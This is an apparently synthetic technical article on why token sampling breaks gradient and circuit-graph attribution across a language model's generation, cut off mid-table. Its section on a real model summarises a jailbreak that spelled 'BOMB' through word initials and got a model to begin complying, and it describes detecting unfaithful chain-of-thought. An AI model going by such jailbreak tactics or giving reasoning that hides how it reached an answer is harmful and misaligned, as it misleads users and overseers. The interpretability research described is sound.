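# How token sampling interrupts causal attribution across a language model's generation

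## What happens when a language model chooses its next token?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In each run, the network scores every token that could come next. A separate procedure then picks one, usually at random with better odds for higher scores, and adds it to the input for the next run. Causal attribution is the attempt to identify which parts of the input or the network were responsible for a given output. Most attribution tools are designed for a single run, from input to scores. But a written answer can take hundreds or thousands of runs, and the token picked after each one becomes part of the input to every later run.

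Attribution also tends to assume that inputs and outputs are distinct. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that language models blur this distinction. A model that writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text before the answer) then takes that text as input, so each sentence of the reasoning is an effect of the text before it and a possible cause of the text after it.

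### From prompt to probabilities

The loop starts with a prompt, such as a customer's message to a support system. A tokenizer, a small separate program, splits the prompt into tokens and gives each one its index in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network can't do much arithmetic with an index, so it first looks up the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. After this lookup, each position in the text has one running vector, and every layer of the network adds something to it (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The attention part of each layer brings in information from other positions, and the rest transforms each position separately.

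The network predicts the next token from the vector that its last layer produces at the final position. For each entry in the vocabulary, it multiplies this vector number by number with the entry's learned vector, adds up the products, and adds a learned constant. The result is the entry's logit, or raw score. One run from input to logits is called a forward pass.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case small enough to check by hand. The text so far is "refund order please", the final vector is (1.0, 0.5), and the vocabulary has just four entries, each standing for something a support agent might do. The learned vector for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), with no added constant, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same sum gives 1.35 for "escalate the case", 1.0 for "ask for clarification" and −1.0 for "deny the request". (A real tokenizer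 would split each of these phrases into several tokens.)

Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number set by the user or developer. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. At $T = 1$ the formula returns the distribution the model learned (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which concentrates probability on the top token, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

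Up to this point the process is deterministic, because a forward pass produces the same probabilities every time it runs with the same tokens, weights and numerical conditions.

### The sampling step

Next comes the choice. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and involves no chance at all. (The softmax formula breaks down at $T = 0$, and software that accepts a temperature of zero usually just switches to greedy decoding.)

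Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. In the usual mechanism, which Hydari and Iqbal describe, the sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that each token covers a stretch as long as its probability. It then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. In the support example at $T = 1$, "look up the order" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and "escalate the case" covers the next one, up to 0.839, so a draw of 0.70 selects "escalate the case". The draw normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random, so restoring the generator to the same state reproduces the draw.

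Two common rules trim the list before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A fixed $k$ can keep poor candidates when the distribution is sharp and discard good ones when it is flat. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, instead keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that this set grows or shrinks with the shape of the distribution.

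Applied to the toy logits, the rules give these chances:

| Rule | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Top-k, k = 2, T = 1 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9, T = 1 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

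The network computed the same four logits in every row. Only the rule for using them differs, but such differences can add up to quite different writing over a long text.

Once the program has a token, it appends the token to the text. It then uses the token's index to look up its vector in the embedding table, and feeds that vector into the network at a new position for the next forward pass. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

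The embedding lookup discards the probabilities of the candidate tokens. Suppose the model samples "deny the request", which had a probability of 0.019. Its embedding enters the network exactly as it would have with a probability of 0.99. The vector depends only on which token was chosen, so a derivative can't be traced through this step. The consequences of the choice can be large. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, it determines whether a program opens the customer's order or hands the dispute to a human, which affects everything that follows.

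### Two routes from an earlier position to a later one

Some information about how the candidate tokens compared remains after sampling, though. The vector that produced the logits was computed at one position in the text, and later positions can still draw on the network's activity there through attention.

In every layer, the network computes three more vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, attention compares its query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. In one attention step from the support example, the final position's weights are 0.309 on "refund", 0.440 on "order" and 0.251 on itself. A mask prevents each position from using information from later positions.

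Because of the mask, new tokens can't change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the program keeps these in memory instead of computing them again. These stored activations are called the KV cache. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and so takes up a lot of memory for reasoning models, whose chains of thought can be hundreds or thousands of tokens longer than the prompt.

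Krishnamurthy puts the whole loop in one line that is useful here. Call the stored activations $S_t$ and the newly chosen token $x_{t+1}$. Then

$$S_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(S_t, x_{t+1})$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the network's fixed and fully deterministic computation. The next state depends on the old state and on the token, and on nothing else. So there are exactly two ways for something at an earlier position to affect a later one. It can change which token comes out of the sampling step, and the network then takes in a different token. This is the text route. Or it can persist in the stored activations and reach later positions through attention, even if every chosen token stays the same. This is the cache route.

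The text route is easy to accept because it is obvious that a changed word may change what follows. Showing that models also use the cache route requires an experiment, because the cache doesn't appear in the text.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies a model that solves additions with a row of filler dots before the answer. The dots are the same for every problem, so as text they carry no information about it. The experimenters copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into a second problem that differed in one addend. With 50 dots and 405 pairs of problems, this moved the first problem's answer from rank 88 to rank 18 among the second problem's candidates. Twelve positions produced 93% of that shift. Most of the changed answers were garbled rather than the first problem's answer, so the dots hold only part of the computation.

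In ordinary prompts, too, a few positions can hold a conclusion by the end of prefill, the forward pass over the prompt that precedes generation. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that swapping in the stored activations of the eight most influential positions reproduced 74 to 79% of the effect on a later decision, while eight random positions reproduced at most 3.5%. When the experimenters planted activations for the opposite conclusion, the decision followed the planted conclusion rather than the one in the prompt.

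Both experiments concern positions whose tokens the model didn't choose, whereas *MEMENTO* (2026) covers text that the model wrote itself. The paper fine-tuned models to reason in blocks, summarize each block, and then continue with the block hidden and only the summary visible. Normally, a summary's stored activations are computed while its block is still visible. For comparison, *MEMENTO* recomputed them from the prompt and the summaries alone, without changing the wording of any finished summary. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model wasn't trained with activations of this kind, and the second figure is based on 8 runs per problem, compared with 64 for the first. Still, a 15-point gap is hard to explain if the wording of the summaries carried all the information the model used.

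This last case also shows that the two routes mix. The keys and values at a generated token depend on both the token and everything the network read from the cache while processing it. To tell the routes apart, one has to ask what would happen if the tokens stayed fixed.

### Some vocabulary for causes

Attribution means assigning each input, token or internal component its share of influence on an output. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) write the attribution for a generated token as a list of scores, one for each earlier token.

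A gradient is a set of derivatives, each giving the rate at which an output, such as a logit, changes when a quantity inside the network changes very slightly. Zhang and colleagues call it a local proxy because the slope at one point may not predict the effects of a large change.

An intervention makes the change for real. The experimenter forces an internal quantity to a new value, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the output with that of the untouched run. (The transplants above were interventions.)

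A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out a particular computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds circuits from features, which are interpretable units extracted from the network's activity. For one prompt, it graphs how the features affect one another and the logit of one target token. We call this a "circuit graph" because Walker and Ewetz use Anthropic's own term, "attribution graph", for a graph whose nodes are tokens.

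### A model with two choices

We can compare what different methods measure using a very small example. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question, writes one token of reasoning, either A or B, and then answers "yes" or "no". While processing the prompt, the model activates a feature with strength $x = 0.4$. It samples both the reasoning token and the answer at temperature 1.

With only two candidates the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the first candidate's logit minus the second's. The whole model then fits in three lines:

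$$P(A) = \sigma(x) = 0.599$$

$$P(\text{yes} \mid A) = \sigma(2.0 + 0.5x) = 0.900$$

$$P(\text{yes} \mid B) = \sigma(-1.6 + 0.5x) = 0.198$$

The feature appears in all three lines. In the first, it shifts the odds between A and B. This is the text route, because the answer depends heavily on which token the model wrote. The $0.5x$ in the other two lines is the cache route, because the feature's strength persists in the prompt's stored activations and raises the answer slightly whichever token came first.

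There are four possible runs. A then "yes" has probability 0.539, A then "no" 0.060, B then "yes" 0.079, and B then "no" 0.322. Adding the two that end in "yes" gives an overall P(yes) of 0.618. A real model has too many possible runs to list. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just twenty tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, so any practical method has to sample some of them, fix one, or approximate.

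Suppose the model ran once and produced A, then "yes". If we hold A fixed, $x$ can only have acted through the $0.5x$ term, which adds 0.2 to a logit difference that would otherwise have been 2.0. If we let the first token vary, $x$ also made A more likely, and "yes" is very likely after A but rare in the other branch. But A had a fair chance of being sampled even without the feature, so it is unclear how much $x$ caused the "yes".

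## Why do gradients and circuit graphs stop at the chosen token?

We can measure the feature's influence by taking the derivative of P(yes) with respect to $x$. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the derivative of one output with respect to every internal quantity in a single backward sweep. It relies on the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of all the steps along a path. On the text route, one of those steps is the choice of a token, and its derivative is zero.

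### The zero in the chain

Suppose the sampler drew 0.30 when it picked the reasoning token. A covers the stretch from 0 to 0.599, so the model wrote A. If $x$ rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the stretch grows to 0.601, and a draw of 0.30 still gives A. The token would switch to B only if $x$ fell below about −0.85, because A's stretch would then end before 0.30.

For a given draw, the chosen token is therefore a step function of the logits. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The same is true of greedy decoding, where the jumps occur when the top two logits tie.

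Differentiating through the embedding lookup doesn't solve this. We can write the chosen token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, and that step is differentiable. But the chain rule also needs the derivative of the list with respect to the logits, which is zero wherever it exists. In practice, the software usually doesn't compute this derivative at all, because the sampler returns the token's index as an integer. Automatic differentiation tools don't track integers, so they treat a token the model just wrote the same way as one the user typed.

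The log-probability of the chosen token is differentiable, even though the choice itself is not. In the example, the derivative of $\log P(A)$ with respect to $x$ is 1 − 0.599 = 0.401, so the feature made A more likely. But this derivative doesn't measure how choosing A affected the answer. *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says circuit discovery has stayed within a single forward pass because there is no gradient through the token choice. It proposes using an estimator from reinforcement learning to recover the missing derivative from many sampled runs.

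### What the zero hides

The derivative through the token is zero for almost every individual draw, but the average over draws still changes with $x$, so there is a derivative to recover. Raising $x$ by 0.01 raises P(A) by 0.0024. Out of 10,000 draws, about 24 are close enough to the jump to switch from B to A, and the chance of "yes" in each of those runs rises from 0.198 to 0.900. That adds about 17 "yes" answers.

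The product rule gives the exact split:

$$\frac{dP(\text{yes})}{dx} = \underbrace{P(A)\,\frac{dP(\text{yes}\mid A)}{dx} + P(B)\,\frac{dP(\text{yes}\mid B)}{dx}}_{\text{cache route}} + \underbrace{\frac{dP(A)}{dx}\Big[P(\text{yes}\mid A) - P(\text{yes}\mid B)\Big]}_{\text{text route}}$$

The slope of a sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the chance of "yes" rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.900 × 0.100 = 0.0449 after A and 0.5 × 0.198 × 0.802 = 0.0793 after B. Weighting these rates by the chances of A and B gives 0.0587 for the cache route. On the text route, P(A) rises at a rate of 0.599 × 0.401 = 0.2403, and choosing A instead of B raises the chance of "yes" by 0.7024, so this route contributes 0.2403 × 0.7024 = 0.1688. The two routes add up to the full derivative, 0.2275, and about three quarters of it comes from the text route.

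Backpropagation through the finished text "A, yes" returns 0.0449, about a fifth of the total. It omits the text route and measures the cache route only in the branch that the model sampled. If the sampler had picked B, the same procedure would have returned 0.0793. The value 0.0449 correctly measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature once the model has written A, but it does not measure the feature's total influence on the answer.

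The three-quarters figure is specific to this example, in which A and B lead to very different answers. If A and B led to the same answer equally often, the bracket would be zero, and so would the text route's contribution.

### How a circuit graph is built

Circuit graphs have the same gap because they consist of derivatives within one forward pass. Ameisen and colleagues start their construction with the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that transforms every position separately. Individual MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a readable graph. So the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features. Each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training penalized both imitation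 errors and the number of active features. Of as many as 30 million features, only about a hundred were active at a typical position after training.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. The largest one for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, from which the researchers had deliberately excluded easy tokens. They therefore built a local version for each text they studied. They froze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original model's run on that text, then added error terms to correct the transcoder's errors. The local version reproduces the original's outputs exactly, but only for that text.

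Freezing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ then has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. The nodes are token embeddings, active features, error terms and the logits of candidate next tokens. The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the target logits. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behavior.

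In one case, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG", and then to the "DAG" logit. To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for one of the words suppressed the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph.

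The two-choice model needs two such graphs, one for the reasoning token and one for the answer. In the first, the edge from the feature to the logit difference between A and B is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In the second, which treats the text "A" as given, the edge from the feature to the logit difference between "yes" and "no" is 0.2. Both graphs are exact, but no edge connects them.

### Why there is no edge from a logit to the next embedding

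In a graph for the fiftieth token of a reply, the reply's first 49 tokens are inputs, just like the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define edges as running from embeddings, features or error terms to features or logits, so an embedding never has an incoming edge.

In a forward pass, embeddings enter at the bottom of the network and logits come out at the top. Gradients and circuit graphs stop at the chosen token because the network has no connection from the logits at position 49 back down to the embedding at position 50. The sampler makes that link, outside the network. One could still add the edge by hand, but the usual rule would give it a weight of zero, because the rule multiplies by a derivative that is zero here.

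Within the given text, a circuit graph can trace influence from any earlier position, as long as attention carried the information forward, so it covers the cache route for that text. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far such influence reaches in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. For every next token in a set of web documents, they found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the token's logit. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position more than half of the time. The eight preceding tokens were enough to account for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

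*ADAG* traces back from the five highest logits at one position, which include tokens the model could have chosen but didn't. Such a graph can show what favored each candidate, but it has no nodes for the text that would have followed the tokens that weren't chosen.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues write that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

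This second gap was fixable. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each raw attention score into products of one feature at the query position and one at the key position. In the "Sally" example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle were among those that helped direct attention to the right word. When the researchers removed these features from the key side of the relevant attention heads, the model gave generic aunt names instead. This worked because attention scores are computed inside the forward pass, from activations that the method can already break into features. The fix doesn't extend to the sampling step, which happens outside the network.

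### The missing edge in a real model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two cases where this matters. The first is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. It contained four words whose initials spell "BOMB" and instructions to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word and began to comply. In the circuit graph for "BOMB", separate groups of features promoted separate letters, and nothing combined them into a word. The model also had roughly a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMH" instead. Features for explosives became active only when the model read its own "BOMB" as input.

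So the coded prompt is linked to the later explosives features through the written token "BOMB". Neither graph includes that link, because the graph for "BOMB" ends just before the token is written, and a graph for any later word takes the token as given.

The second case is a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. Haiku normally refuses. When the researchers suppressed the features for this danger on the prompt, the model wrote the advertisement but eventually added a warning. They attribute the warning to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the reply, where they hadn't suppressed those features. The graph that guided the experiment was for the first word of the refusal, so it couldn't have included this effect.

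The researchers could observe it only because they changed the features and then let the model keep writing, which doesn't require a derivative through the sampling step. They used the same method on a model trained to have certain odd habits. It ended an answer about law schools by telling the user to call 911 in 42% of 50 sampled continuations and to vote in 56%. When the researchers inhibited one group of features, these rates fell to 6% and 0%. They used a circuit graph to identify the features, but had to rerun the model to measure the percentages.

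### The stated scope

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no insight into reasoning that doesn't come down to one "crux" token, because each graph covers a single output token. They hadn't scaled it to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. The method also does badly on obscure or garbled text, because the transcoder has few features for it, and on questions about why a model did *not* do something, because inactive features don't appear in the graph.

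Reading the graphs also takes time, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. According to the summary, the method will have to improve before it can handle long chains of thought, which run to thousands of words.

Circuit graphs are also imperfectly accurate within one forward pass. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

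Some of these limits can be reduced with more work, and this may already be happening. *ADAG*, for instance, labels groups of features automatically, and its experiments include a model with 32 billion parameters. But a bigger transcoder or a faster computer would not remove the restriction to one output token, because it would improve the graph of each forward pass without adding an edge between one pass and the next.

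### Five difficulties that are easy to run together

In their ICLR 2026 talk on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) listed five reasons why reasoning models are hard to interpret: they have serial depth, their generation is stochastic, discrete and non-differentiable, and the right unit of analysis is still an open question. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

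Serial depth, the number of computations that have to happen one after another, grows with every token the model writes. Even if models passed smooth vectors from one step to the next instead of tokens, small errors in an explanation could still build up over so many steps.

"Stochastic" and "discrete" are the two terms people most often confuse. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, as does restoring the random number generator to the same state, but the output is still one token from a fixed list. Suppose the two-choice model picks its reasoning token greedily and samples only the answer. It writes A whenever $x$ is above zero and B whenever $x$ is below zero. At $x = 0.4$ the derivative of P(yes) is now 0.0449, which is the full derivative because a tiny change in $x$ can't affect the token. But as $x$ falls past zero, P(yes) jumps from 0.88 to 0.17. Greedy decoding therefore makes the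 fixed-text derivative correct, but a very poor guide to the effect of larger changes to the feature.

Sampling makes the model's average behavior differentiable, even though each run is discrete, because averaging over draws turns the jump into a smooth curve. This is why the sampled version of the model has a text-route derivative of 0.1688 and the greedy version has none.

The lack of a derivative is a problem only for methods that use one. Setting $x$ to zero in the original two-choice model, with both tokens sampled, lowers P(yes) from 0.618 to 0.524, and we can estimate this drop by running the model many times with and without the change. Macar and colleagues apply this approach to text by resampling the reasoning from a chosen sentence onward and comparing the outcomes.

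The unit of analysis still has to be chosen. A model samples one token at a time, but many tokens are close to forced by the ones before them, and a single idea usually takes several. Macar and colleagues use sentences, which they suggest should have the role in a reasoning model that activations have in a forward pass. This choice is a judgment about what is useful to look at and doesn't follow from how the models work.

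### Tracing at selected tokens

Since each graph covers one token, circuit researchers can reasonably choose to trace only the tokens that matter. Lindsey and colleagues did this by hand. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so they traced back from that word as a stand-in for the decision to refuse. This works well when researchers can tell in advance which token reflects the decision, but in a long chain of thought it often isn't obvious.

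Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) automated the selection in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Their method, CIE-Scorer, is meant to detect unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, it first discards the tokens with the lowest entropy, where the model was nearly certain what to write. It then replaces each remaining candidate with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. The tokens with the best combination of these two scores go into a small circuit graph for the sentence. The graph traces back from the last selected token and includes only features at selected tokens.

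CIE-Scorer uses a graph neural network to compress each sentence's circuit graph into a vector. It computes a second vector for each sentence by averaging the language model's activations over the sentence's tokens at one middle layer. It then builds two graphs of the whole chain of thought, one from each set of vectors, with sentences as nodes. The score is a distance between these graphs that counts differences in both nodes and connections. Training on labeled examples makes the distance small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning.

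Shen and colleagues tested this on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that human annotators had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. The questions covered logic (LogicQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biology (a subset of Humanity's Last Exam). The table compares CIE-Scorer with the best result from any other method on each measure. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful cases that the method flags.

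| Dataset | CIE-Scorer, accuracy | Best other, accuracy | CIE-Scorer, F1 | Best other, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7% | 76.2% |

CIE-Scorer ranks first in every comparison, but its F1 margins are small, and almost a third of its verdicts on logic questions are wrong (69% accuracy). The next-best method on most measures was a language model that graded the written reasoning against a rubric, without access to the network's internals.

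CIE-Scorer traced 62 to 69% fewer tokens than CRV, an earlier method that traces circuits at all token positions, and needed about half the peak memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. CIE-Scorer also seems to select useful tokens. Its average accuracy over the four datasets was 75.5%, compared with 65.5% when it selected tokens by entropy alone and 69.0% when it used only the replacement test.

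The method works fairly well as a detector, but it doesn't restore the missing edge. In the graphs of the whole chain of thought, each sentence is connected to the next one and to later sentences whose vectors are similar. Neither kind of connection measures whether a later sentence would have been different if the model had chosen another token earlier. Two sentences can be similar because both restate the question, and a single wrong digit can redirect a calculation without making the sentences around it any more alike. Order and similarity do help to predict the annotators' labels, since removing either kind of connection lowered average accuracy by about five points.

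CIE-Scorer does cross the sampling step during selection. Each time it replaces a token and has the model rewrite the sentence, it gets a small sample of what another choice would have led to. It uses these results to rank tokens, but not to add edges to the sentence graphs.

In the two-choice model, an edge connecting the graph for A to the graph for "yes" would need three numbers to recover the text route. The first graph gives the feature's effect on the logit difference between A and B, and the forward pass behind it gives P(A), which is enough to work out the first number, 0.2403. The second forward pass gives the 0.900 chance of "yes" after A. The third number is the 0.198 chance of "yes" after B, which neither graph contains because the model never wrote B. Getting it requires putting B into the text and running the model again.

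## How do temperature and sampling rules alter what gets written?

How often the two-choice model writes B depends on its sampling settings as well as its logits. Even with the same settings, two runs of one prompt can produce different texts because their random draws differ. The runs stay identical until the draws select different tokens, and from then on every forward pass has a different input. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a program that writes database queries. One run produces `WHERE status = 'active'` and another produces `WHERE status IN ('active', 'pending')`, and the two queries can return different records. The runs may later produce the same words, but the differing token stays in the text, and every later position can attend to it.

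### Positions where the choice matters

At most positions, the model is nearly certain what comes next, so two runs are unlikely to diverge there. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured a model's uncertainty with entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as more tokens share it. They collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition mathematics problems at temperature 1. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. The choice between A and B has an entropy of 0.674 (with natural logarithms), which would put it barely in the top fifth.

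But an uncertain choice can still be unimportant. The choice between A and B, for example, wouldn't matter if both led to "yes" equally often. Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" and report that many of them are words such as "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of an argument. Other studies found a weaker connection between entropy and importance. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a role in planning the solution, and many of the rest only varied the phrasing. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1% of tokens by entropy were mostly things like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. Low entropy is therefore a good reason to ignore a position, though high entropy isn't enough to show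 that one matters.

### Forking Paths

Testing whether a token choice matters requires running the model again with the other token. In late 2024, several groups began studying how single tokens affect the outcome. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) looked for tokens that lead to wrong answers, and found candidates with little computation by comparing a model trained on correct reasoning with one trained on incorrect reasoning. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) described searching for "pivotal" tokens, which sharply change the chance of solving a problem, and using them as training data.

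In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined more than whether answers were right or wrong. They took 30 items from each of seven tasks and had GPT-3.5 write one base response to each item. At every position in the response, they substituted each token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens, and sampled 30 continuations for each. A second model extracted the final answers, which gave a distribution of outcomes for every position and every alternative token. Each item took about a million tokens and cost roughly $2.

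They analyzed the results in two ways. First, a statistical model looked for change points, where the outcome distribution shifts abruptly along the base response. Second, they estimated the response's survival rate, which is the chance of sampling all the way to the end without picking a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution. (With two possible answers, a change from 50–50 to 93–7 would be large enough to count.)

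| Task | Responses with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step trivia (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Story writing | 7% | 0.27 |

The coin-flip row has no change points but a survival rate of only 0.20 because change points concern the response the model generated, whereas survival also counts unlikely tokens it could have sampled instead. The small chance of sampling such a token at each position adds up over a whole response.

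In one trivia question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the base response named Mia Sara instead. After that, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer. Some forks were less obvious. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch, also found that common branching tokens in mathematics were small symbols such as "=", "−" and "(". On one benchmark, 83% of the branching points were inside or right after a key step.

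Bigelow and colleagues may have somewhat underestimated survival rates, because they weighted each sampled continuation by its probability even though likely continuations already appear more often in a sample. In a long text, a few of the 30 continuations can then dominate the estimate, so large shifts between tokens are more likely to appear by chance. This is less of a concern for examples such as the actress question, where the outcome stays changed over many later positions.

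### How much one token can change

Before a token is written, the chance of an outcome is the average of its chances after each candidate token, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. So writing a token with probability $q$ can't change the chance of any outcome by more than $1 - q$. In the two-choice model, writing A raises P(yes) from 0.618 to 0.900. This rise of 0.282 is the 0.401 chance that the model would have written B, multiplied by the 0.702 difference in P(yes) between the branches.

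This limit matters for judging the most detailed token-level study of reasoning so far, *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They had seven models solve problems from three mathematics benchmarks and sampled 64 continuations after every token, which took 4,047 GPU-hours. They called a token a cliff if the rate of correct answers fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. To test whether cliffs cause failures, they drew fresh continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in each incorrect solution. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from just before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% of those from just after. Of the solutions that contained a cliff, 32% still reached the right answer.

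Ko and colleagues sorted the cliffs by the probabilities the model gave the tokens. "Sampled-off" cliffs, where the sampler picked something other than the top token, made up 53% of the cliffs for Llama 3.1 8B but 18% for Qwen3-8B. The largest group for Qwen3-8B, at 48%, was "deterministic" cliffs, where the model gave the token a probability above 0.99. The paper concludes that larger models fail less through unlucky draws and more through tokens they give a high probability.

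But a token with a probability above 0.99 can't lower the chance of success by more than 0.01, and the test only flags drops of at least 0.18. Unless the continuations were sampled under different conditions from the original, the cliffs flagged at such tokens must be mostly noise. With 64 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the test gives a false alarm about three times per thousand tokens, and long solutions have thousands of tokens. This problem doesn't affect the results for sampled-off cliffs or the comparison with fresh continuations.

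### The two-choice model at different temperatures

Suppose we apply a temperature $T$ to the first choice only and leave the answer at temperature 1. Then $p = P(A) = \sigma(x/T)$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

The table shows the results for $x = 0.4$. The last three columns split the derivative of P(yes) into its two routes, as before.

| T | P(A) | Sensitivity of P(A) to x | P(yes) | Text route | Cache route | Total |
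|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.177 | 0.888 | 0.124 | 0.046 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.428 | 0.682 | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.240 | 0.618 | 0.169 | 0.059 | 0.227 |
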